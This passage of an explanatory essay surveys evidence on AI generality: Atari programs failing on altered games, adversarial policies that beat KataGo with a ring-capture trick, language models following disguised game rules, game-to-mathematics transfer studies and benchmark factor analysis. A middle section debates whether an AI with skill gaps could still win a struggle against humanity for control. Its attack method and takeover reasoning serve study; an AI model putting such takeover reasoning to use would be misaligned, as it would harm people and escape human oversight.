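Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. In his view, AlphaGo Zero added one more, but most real problems still require complicated combinations of tools. He didn't see how finding another tool could be much evidence about whether a few would ever be enough. A useful test, proposed by one reader of the exchange, is whether AI systems become more capable over many years without becoming more complicated.

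The later programs support Yudkowsky on one point. A learning procedure that DeepMind had developed for Go also worked on other problems, and MuZero didn't even need to be given the rules. But people still had to restate each problem, which is the sort of work Hanson expected to remain. Language models have since lent some support to both views. Their basic training method is simple and works across many subjects, as Yudkowsky might have hoped to show, but they learn from a vast amount of human writing, the accumulated content that Hanson thought mattered and that AlphaGo Zero did without.

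### Atari games with small changes

MuZero and other programs can far exceed human scores on Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this kind of skill remains when the game changes slightly. Most of their changes made the games easier. Earlier researchers had mostly made games harder, so a lower score could simply reflect the added difficulty.

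They did this by editing the game's memory as it ran. In one version of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player are gone. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the computer's paddle normally moves up and down with the ball, so a program can tell roughly where the ball is from the paddle alone. In the altered game, that paddle stays still while the ball flies towards the program's side. The ball is as easy to see as before, but programs that had learned to rely on the paddle played worse.

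The researchers tested game-playing programs on about 30 altered versions of 17 games. Each program had trained on 200 million frames of a game, which is more than five weeks of continuous play. Every type of program scored lower overall on the altered versions. The researchers also recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Average human scores rose on the altered versions of 13 games. They fell slightly on Bankheist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze. On the same 15 changes, even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard programs, lost more than half its score on 10 games.

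The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the programs. The researchers picked the 15 changes partly because most programs did badly on them and they expected people to do well. People also always played the altered version last, after more practice, and they already knew that a chicken can walk past a parked car. IMPALA still averaged above the level of expert human players across the wider set of changes, so a large drop did not always mean poor play.

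Still, these tasks are about as close to the original games as anyone could devise, and the trained systems' skills often failed to transfer. Programs that first identify the objects on the screen did better. They coped well with changes of colour, and one type, which uses simple rules about those objects to make decisions, performed only about 20 percent worse overall. But most changes to how a game worked still hurt their performance badly. Brooks's remark that Deep Blue and AlphaGo would cope badly with a small change in the rules also applies to these much more recent programs.

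### Go programs against unusual opponents

A Go program can fail even when the rules stay the same. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could also use that copy's network to predict its replies. The adversary was trained only to beat KataGo and did not have to become good at Go.

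The team's first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only when KataGo played without search. Adding a simple rule about passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule and found a much deeper weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then slowly surrounded it. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent. It often detected the threat only one move before losing the whole ring.

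KataGo's strength depends partly on how much it searches, which researchers measure in visits per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human, and the adversary beat it in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

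Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which played poorly apart from one trick that worked on KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

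KataGo's developer soon added ring positions to the program's training, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness. The table gives the results after researchers trained a new adversary against each defended program.

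| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A person would see little difference between them, but training against one version did not reliably protect KataGo from the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

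The defences gave some protection. One adversary that started without seeing the nine rounds of training beat the resulting program 81 percent of the time at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Attacks also generally took more computation. The researchers could run a copy of each program and train against it for as long as they liked, so their win rates reflect what a determined attacker can do rather than how an ordinary opponent would fare.

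Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so training doesn't expose them. If that is right, self-play let AlphaZero learn three games without human help but also left gaps that a beginner could learn to avoid. KataGo's record against normal opponents was excellent evidence that it would beat other normal opponents, but poor evidence about positions that such opponents never create.

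### Language models and the rules of unfamiliar games

A general model can at least attempt a new game without further training, because a user can give it the rules in writing. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested how well four models could follow such rules in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They used General Game Playing, a research framework in which a program receives a game's rules in a formal language just before it plays. Watson's 2011 *Jeopardy!* match left out clues with spoken instructions, which would have tested a similar ability.

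The study covered 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. It tested whether the models understood what the rules allowed, not whether they could win. Given a position and a move, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the next position exactly right 95.6 percent of the time. It listed all the legal moves correctly in 83.9 percent of positions. When given five moves in a row from the start of a game, it got the final position exactly right 73.4 percent of the time.

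The models might have done well because they had read about chess, not because they could apply the rules they were given. To test this, the researchers replaced meaningful names such as "cell" and "capture" with numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings of characters, and left the logic unchanged. The table shows how often each model got the position after five moves exactly right.

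| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept most of its accuracy and, on a measure that gives partial credit, did slightly better with random strings than with the original names. But GPT-OSS lost about four-fifths or more of its exact answers, so much of its apparent skill depended on familiar words. All four models gave the fewest exact answers when ordinary words appeared in the wrong places, presumably because a word's usual meaning interferes with its role in the game.

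Some mistakes also reflect the models' expectations. The rules of a trading game called Farmers lacked two provisions that common sense would suggest, and the models played as if the rules included them, as a person might. Disguising a game also cannot rule out all help from memory, since a model might recognise a well-known game from its structure alone. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed many sets of rules whose text contained nothing familiar, which no AlphaZero network could do.

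Dedicated programs are still much more precise. Any chess engine can list the legal moves in a position perfectly, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did so without error in only 15 percent of the chess positions. The four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores reflect what was possible in 2025 more than a current limit.

SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to follow a person's instructions in three-dimensional video games. It sees only the screen and controls the game through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that it could carry out instructions in games it had not trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and could apply what it had learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. It still had trouble with long, multi-step tasks. Carrying out an instruction is also easier than beating an expert, but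 the same trained system worked in new games, while the Atari programs failed even after small changes to games they had trained on.

### Winning without being better at everything

According to the sceptical argument about Watson, an AI would have to succeed at a great many tasks to achieve dominance. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post on LessWrong, uses chess to argue that an AI could win a contest against humanity while being worse than people at some things.

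According to the post, Stockfish is rated 3,700, compared with a human record of 2,882. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player who is *d* points ahead should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Stockfish's 818-point lead gives about 0.99. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but Stockfish would almost certainly beat the world champion.

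Stockfish still misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. The post's example is a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. White has extra pieces but can't use them to win, and Black can hold the draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the game is drawn because 50 moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. The author concludes that an AI that beat people at everything except a set of abstract puzzles could probably still take over the world.

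A commenter explained that the weakness has survived because developers accept a change to Stockfish only if it does well in a long series of test games. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not usually added enough strength to be worth the complexity. The author replied that fixing how Stockfish handles fortresses would leave a deeper problem, which is that it doesn't grasp a position as a whole the way people do.

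This argument fails for KataGo. It too was far stronger than any human and had a weakness that beginners could understand, but its opponents could deliberately create positions that exposed the weakness and win almost every game. A gap in an AI's abilities is harmless to it only if its opponents can't force it into situations where the gap matters. People have had decades to look for a reliable way to do this to chess engines and have not found one. In a struggle over "control of the future" (the post's phrase), nobody knows which abilities would matter or which gaps people could exploit.

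In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that skill at games is a good guide to such a struggle. The two computer scientists, writing when GPT-3 was still a prominent model, expected AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they think greater intelligence helps much less with long-term strategy than with work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They argue that companies and countries are chaotic systems, so beyond a certain point in the future even a brilliant planner can predict no better than a simple rule of thumb.

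Barak and Edelman also object to picturing the contest as AI against unaided humans, since people would have AI tools for short-term work. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with one that AI runs entirely, and they expect the AI-run company to have no overwhelming advantage.

Among Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above and mayors about 0.6. Leadership therefore doesn't seem to go to the people with the highest scores. But the heads of smaller companies scored lower, at about 0.6 for medium-sized companies and 0.4 for the smallest, so ability may help with running something large. In any case, differences among people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

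AlphaZero's history supports Barak and Edelman's argument. It became superhuman by playing huge numbers of games with exact results, and no one can run a country a million times to find out which policies work. The Go attacks also resemble the contest Barak and Edelman describe, because people with a narrow tool and a modest amount of computing defeated a system that no human could beat in normal play. One of them then did it without the tool.

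But the attackers had a fixed copy of KataGo to practise on, and they could lose any number of games without consequence. People facing a hostile AI might have neither advantage, especially if it could change its behaviour once they found a weakness. Barak and Edelman's concession about hacking is also compatible with the Stockfish argument, because an AI that could win enough short contests of that kind might not need to be a better long-term strategist than its opponents.

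## Whether training in one field improves another

A trained AlphaZero network could play only the game it had learned, but a language model can attempt both games and mathematics, so researchers can train it on games and test whether it gets better at mathematics. Several groups have tried this since 2025 and reported gains. Others have trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects.

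### How to isolate the effect of training

Comparing trained and untrained copies of a model shows whether training in one field raised its score in another, but the score can rise without any skill carrying over. Programs that mark benchmarks usually look for an answer in a fixed form, such as a letter inside a box. A model that reasons correctly but leaves out the box gets no credit, and almost any training that rewards correct formatting will fix that. To check whether this explains a gain from training on a game, researchers can train another copy on the same game with the same reward for formatting, but with random moves marked as correct. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a mathematics test before training, 50 percent after proper training on the game and 47 percent after training with random moves. Learning the game then accounts for only 3 of the 10 points gained.

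The new training data must also not contain any test questions. Games make this easier because a program can generate endless new positions, although the original model may already have been trained on some test questions. A comparison of two kinds of training should also use about the same number of examples and the same computing time for each, much as studies of chess lessons need an active control group.

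### From games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play three small games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation over resources. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and earned 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each, or about 25 hours on eight high-end processors for the smallest model.

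The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage regardless of how well it reasons. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted the average result for that game and role from each reward. If first players average 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.3 instead of −1. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent.

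The table gives average scores on eight tests: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model to copy 25,000 winning games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before | After copying games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
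| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play raised the averages of the three "Base" models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, by 8 to 10.5 points. The Llama model, which could already follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and DeepSeek's model, which had already trained on reasoning problems, gained 1.4. Training on games seems to help most when a model still lacks something that ordinary training would also give it.

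*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on the smallest model with the official code. The average score on the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5 percent, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Much of the difference comes from three mathematics contests with only 30 or 40 questions each. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each contest, whereas the new scores appear to come from single attempts, so two more or fewer correct answers would change a score by at least 5 points. On the other five tests, the average gain was 7.4 points in the repeat and 9.5 in the original, so the repeat reproduced most of the effect.

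*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and already follows instructions, on two games with pictures. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers generated 36,000 training examples of each game. The last column of the table shows results for MM-Eureka, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained on mathematics.

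| Test | Before | Snake | Rotation | Both games | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 55.0% | 57.9% | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D objects (CLEVR+) | 54.9% | 82.6% | 80.7% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| College subjects | 45.7% | 46.2% | 45.9% | 47.7% | 46.4% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on games beat MM-Eureka, the one trained on mathematics. Its lead on the main mathematics tests was only half a point. Its lead of almost 29 points in geometry depends on one test, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8 percent and the untrained model 45.6. That drop looks more like a problem with the form of the answers than a loss of skill in geometry. On college subjects, the gain came almost entirely from one test, MMMU, where the score rose from 54.3 to 58.0 percent. On the harder version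 of that test, it rose only from 37.0 to 37.4.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, tested abilities further from mathematics. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three games for up to 250 rounds. In one game the model picked the best choice from a table of payoffs, and another was tic-tac-toe. In the third, Who's the Spy, four players describe a secret word and try to work out who has a different one. The tests covered general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro), writing a sentence from given words, and judging social situations. The larger model averaged 53.4 percent before training. Training on payoff tables alone raised this to 55.0, tic-tac-toe to 56.3 and Who's the Spy to 54.0.

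### Skill or better answer format

Xie and colleagues compared training on correct moves with training on random ones. In Snake, training on correct moves raised the model's average score on mathematics, geometry and CLEVR+ from 49.1 to 62.3 percent, while training on random moves raised it only to 49.4 percent. The model therefore had to learn something about Snake to improve on the other tasks. Liu and colleagues also found no benefit when the opponent in their games moved at random.

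Better formatting could still explain part of the 27-point jump on CLEVR+. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model to copy Snake solutions, its score fell from 47.7 to 38.0 percent in mathematics and from 44.8 to 32.1 in geometry, but rose from 54.9 to 71.5 on CLEVR+. All six models that others had trained for reasoning also gained at least 10 points on CLEVR+, including some that had become worse at mathematics. Almost any training seems to remove some obstacle on this test, so the jump is poor evidence that Snake teaches arithmetic.

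The small model in *GIFT* shows the problem more clearly. Before training, it scored 27.6 percent on the test of social situations, where guessing among the three options would score about 33. It scored 65.9 percent after training on mathematics, and between 60.7 and 64.1 after training on any one of the games. A model that scores worse than guessing is probably giving answers that the marking program can't read, and four such different kinds of training are unlikely to have taught it the same social skill.

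Before training, the smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that chose moves at random won 24.5 percent. Training the model only on tic-tac-toe raised its win rate at Pig Dice, a simple dice game, from 0.2 percent to 97.6 percent, probably because it had learned to submit valid moves. Over six games, an ordinary instruction-following model averaged 57.6 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for the model trained on all three of the researchers' games.

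But formatting is unlikely to explain all of the gains. On the science and many-subjects tests, Liu and colleagues gave the untrained base models sample questions with answers, which show a model how to format its answers. After training, the smallest model still scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher on these tests, even though it was given no samples.

### What the models may have learned

The science result also suggests that self-play made the model better at using knowledge it already had. Poker and tic-tac-toe don't teach chemistry, so any chemistry the model used must have come from its original training. Self-play may have helped by getting the model to reason for longer or more carefully.

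Liu and colleagues think that games teach general ways of reasoning. They had the language model GPT-4.1 look for three of these in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions produced by the model being trained at different stages of its training. Late in training, that model divided a problem into separate cases in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions, and looked for patterns in 35 percent of games and 45 percent of solutions. It calculated the average payoff of an option in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems need it. All three methods became more common in the games during training. This fits their explanation, but counting how often the model used each method cannot show which ones improved its answers.

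Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to spatial understanding and planning. Their model improved more on questions about coordinates after training on Snake, and more on questions about angles and lengths after training on Rotation. But the instructions for Snake also contained advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by "calculating Manhattan distances", which means counting steps along a grid. Training on Snake raised the main mathematics score from 47.7 to 49.4 percent with such advice, but only to 48.0 percent without it. Most of this small gain therefore depended on telling the model to approach the game mathematically.

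Feng and colleagues went further and rewarded reasoning that seemed likely to be useful elsewhere. They used the same three games as Liu and colleagues, but adjusted the reward for each game:

adjusted reward = game reward × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The game reward was again the result minus the average for that role. GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and gave it a score φ between 0 and 1 for how abstract, well structured and principled it was. "King usually wins, so bet" would score low, while listing the possible cases and calculating each payoff would score high. The other score, ψ, ran from −1 to 1 and measured whether the reasoning deepened and adapted during a game. If a win was worth 0.7, φ was 0.5 and ψ was 1, the adjusted reward would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.55.

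Training took about 30 processor-hours, and GPT-4's marking cost about $100. The average score on the eight tests reached 43.3 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for plain self-play in the same laboratory. On a programming test, plain self-play had already raised the score from 67.9 to 77.4 percent, and the new rewards raised it only to 77.9. Without ψ, the model got two fewer questions right out of 30 on one contest and three fewer out of 40 on another, but its scores on the larger tests changed little.

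This experiment is weaker evidence about games than it looks. GPT-4 graded the model's reasoning, with instructions to consider whether it would apply in fields such as mathematics and coding, and to give high marks for citing Bayes' theorem. Training with this grader teaches a model to write like a mathematician, with games as the exercises. The experiment shows that rewarding this style can help, but not how much the games themselves contributed.

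### From mathematics to other fields

Developers often train models on mathematics because the answers are easy to check, and they hope this will also improve reasoning in other fields. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in different ways. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tried its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. Another was fine-tuned to copy correct solutions written by a larger model.

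| Test | Before | Worked examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Common sense | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
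| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The one trained by reinforcement learning also improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while the one trained to copy worked examples got worse on six of them. Scores of 1.7 and 2.3 percent suggest that the second copy often stopped answering in a form the marking program could read. It may therefore not have lost the underlying knowledge, though a user would still find this a serious fault.

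Planning scores rose by more than 54 points under either kind of training, which is more than mathematics itself gained. The untrained model was probably losing marks for the form of its answers, so the gain may overstate how much its planning improved. The average for the other three reasoning tests (science, programming and medicine) rose from 36.6 to 46.2 percent with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 percent with worked examples.

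Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each group of tests, they take the average relative gain (the change in score divided by the starting score). They then divide the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics and multiply by 100, so any positive number counts as transfer. Another copy, which had learned from shorter worked examples, had an index of +741.5 on reasoning tests outside mathematics. That figure comes from the planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3 percent. Without that test, its index would be about −25, meaning the training slightly harmed its performance on the other three.

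The researchers also compared more than 20 publicly available models, and those trained with reinforcement learning again tended to transfer better. These models differ in many ways, so the experiment with copies of one model is stronger evidence. Huan and colleagues think that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less because it builds on solutions the model already produces, whereas training on worked examples forces it to imitate another model. When they asked for a resignation email, training on worked examples had changed how highly the model ranked 158 words or word fragments, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. The draft from the model trained on worked examples was full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for checking a proof but out of place in a resignation email.

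Copying did not always do harm. Three of the models that Liu and colleagues trained to copy games improved by 5.7, 6.6 and 1.2 points. Reinforcement learning also did harm in some cases. When Lyu and colleagues used it to train their larger model on mathematics alone, the model's mathematics score rose from 54.6 to 58.4 percent, but its MMLU score fell from 71.4 to 66.5 and its MMLU-Pro score from 40.2 to 32.5. Their smaller model improved on both of these knowledge tests after the same training. Whether training on mathematics helps in other fields therefore depends on the model as well as the training method.

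### Training on several games

Adding more games helped only a little. Liu and colleagues raised their smallest model's average to 43.4 percent by training it on Kuhn poker alone, and to 44.5 percent by training it on all three games. Feng and colleagues added a programming test to the eight others. Across all nine, training on the three games gave an average of 47.2 percent, compared with 45.9 percent for poker alone. Across the four groups of tests that Xie and colleagues used, training on both Snake and Rotation gave an average of 59.3 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for Rotation alone. Some of that last difference may come from more examples rather than more variety.

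Training on a mix of tasks can also hurt general performance. When Lyu and colleagues trained their larger model on mathematics and all three games in mixed batches, its average on the four general tests fell slightly, from 53.4 to 53.0 percent. When they instead trained it on one task at a time, switching after each update, the average rose to 57.4 percent, about one point higher than after training on tic-tac-toe alone.

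Their explanation uses some calculus. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, η for the size of each update, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ for the gradients of two tasks, which give the direction of change for each. A mixed update moves the model to θ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂). If the tasks take turns, the second gradient is worked out after the first update has already moved the model, and the result is approximately

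θ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + η²*H*₂*g*₁

where *H*₂ describes how the second task's gradient changes as the parameters change. Averaged over both possible orders, the extra term pushes the model towards parameters at which *g*₁ and *g*₂ point in similar directions, so that progress on one task also helps with the other. Lyu and colleagues always used the same repeating order, so this average is only an approximation to what they did. Taking turns also stops one game's long, noisy matches from distorting the updates for another, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

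The paper's headline figure overstates the benefit of games. The paper reports that the larger model averaged 42.0 percent after training on mathematics alone and 57.4 percent with the games added. But the four scores behind the 42.0 figure actually average 52.5, so the gain is about 5 points, not 15. With the smaller model, two games raised the average from 38.3 to 41.1 percent, and adding Who's the Spy lowered it to 40.8.

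### Removing one kind of training

In the reverse case, developers remove material on one field from a model's training and see how much ability remains. The Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

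The trimmed model thus kept 48 of the 57.5 points by which the full version led Kimi K3, apparently without studying attacks. Much of that ability plausibly came from other training. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the new model improved most at tasks that involve repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. Someone who can find a bug in a program and keep revising a fix has many of the skills needed to exploit the bug. If that is the explanation, the training carried over to a fairly similar skill.

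The comparison with Kimi K3 does not isolate the effect of the missing material. The new model also had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Both models share their original training, which may have included plenty of writing about computer security, and a filter can miss material that teaches the same thing under another name.

The drop from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled the model's failures from 9.5 to 19 percent of the test, is closer to a controlled comparison, provided that nothing else changed. But it measures only what the attack material added to the rest of the training. If ordinary programming and attack material teach some of the same skills, removing either one will lower the score only a little, and neither drop will measure how much that material could teach by itself.

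### Distance and direct training

Transfer was uneven even between games. After Xie and colleagues trained a model on Snake and Rotation, its total score over seven Atari games rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pac-Man accounted for 700 of the extra points, while its Pong score did not change and its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on poker, and it won 91.7 percent of its Pig Dice games against the models trained on tic-tac-toe or negotiation, probably because both poker and Pig Dice involve weighing chances.

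Improving at graduate science after training on tic-tac-toe and poker is far transfer, and studies of chess or memory training in people have found little like it. Language models may be more capable of far transfer than people. They start with a great deal of knowledge that they often use badly, so a little practice at careful reasoning can raise their scores in many subjects. This would also explain why models that already reasoned well gained so little.

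Training directly on the target field usually improves a model more than training on games. Training on mathematics raised the smaller model in *GIFT* from 17.2 to 43.2 percent on a mathematics test, while the best single game raised it only to 22.4. The larger model, already fairly good at mathematics, reached 58.4 percent with mathematics and 58.2 with payoff tables, but tic-tac-toe lowered its score from 54.6 to 49.8. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the 14-billion-parameter model of Huan and colleagues from 13.0 to 55.7 percent, while self-play at games raised the 8-billion-parameter model of Liu and colleagues from 12.1 to 26.2. The 14-billion-parameter model had an advantage in size, but that alone probably does not explain such a wide gap. Games are more attractive in fields where reliable problems and answers are scarce,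 because a program can generate as many new positions as training needs.

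## Correlations between test scores across AI models

Training experiments compare copies of a single model, but most people who choose a model have only its scores on some tests and want to know how well it will do at something else. They only need to know whether models that do well on those tests also tend to do well at the other task. Researchers can check this because hundreds of language models now have scores on the same benchmarks. Their methods come from research on human mental tests that Spearman began.

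### Extracting a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so researchers convert each score into standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks' scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together.

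Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. Suppose there are ten benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of 0.72. No benchmark stands out, so all ten get the same weight. Each has a variance of 1 after the conversion, which makes the total variance 10. The first component has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.72 = 7.48, where the 1 is a benchmark's own variance and the nine 0.72s are its correlations with the others. Its share of the total is

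(1 + 9 × 0.72) / 10 ≈ 75 percent

and each of the nine remaining components holds 2.8 percent.

Despite the 75 percent share, a model's score on one test only roughly predicts its score on another. If a model is two standard deviations above average on one benchmark, a correlation of 0.72 makes the best guess for another 0.72 × 2 = 1.44 above. The actual scores of such models spread around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.72²), or about 0.69. If scores follow a bell curve, the model has a 98 percent chance of beating the average on the second benchmark but only a 21 percent chance of being at least two standard deviations above it.

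Using a model's average on all ten benchmarks to predict its score on an eleventh of the same kind reduces the spread around the best guess from 0.69 to 0.55. Adding more tests could not reduce the spread below 0.53, because the remaining variation is specific to the eleventh benchmark.

Factor analysis is a related method that keeps this leftover variation separate. It treats each score as

score = λ × *g* + *e*

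where *g* is the model's position on the general factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores follow the factor), and *e* is everything particular to that benchmark, including errors. Two benchmarks should then correlate at the product of their loadings. In the example, every loading is √0.72, or about 0.85, and the factor accounts for 72 percent of the variance. The principal component's 75 percent is slightly higher because it also absorbs some of *e*.

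Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, they shuffle each benchmark's scores separately among the models, so that any remaining correlation between benchmarks is due to chance. They repeat this many times and keep a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in nearly all the shuffled tables.

### One factor or several

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the correlations. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor. *ADELE technical blog* treats this disagreement as a sign that researchers had not met the conditions for factor analysis, which include having a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may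 need a different one.

According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that the general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the scores seemed to depend on acquired knowledge and gave little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

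Ruan and colleagues used these correlations for forecasting in 2024. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they used principal component analysis to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers, from which they predicted its performance on other tasks.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, taken from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Because this figure comes from factor analysis, it implies a typical correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks, slightly higher than in the worked example. All ten loadings were above 0.76, so even the two benchmarks least tied to the factor should correlate at nearly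 0.6. In studies of people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. A good score therefore seems to be better evidence of other abilities in a language model than in a person, at least for abilities that benchmarks test.

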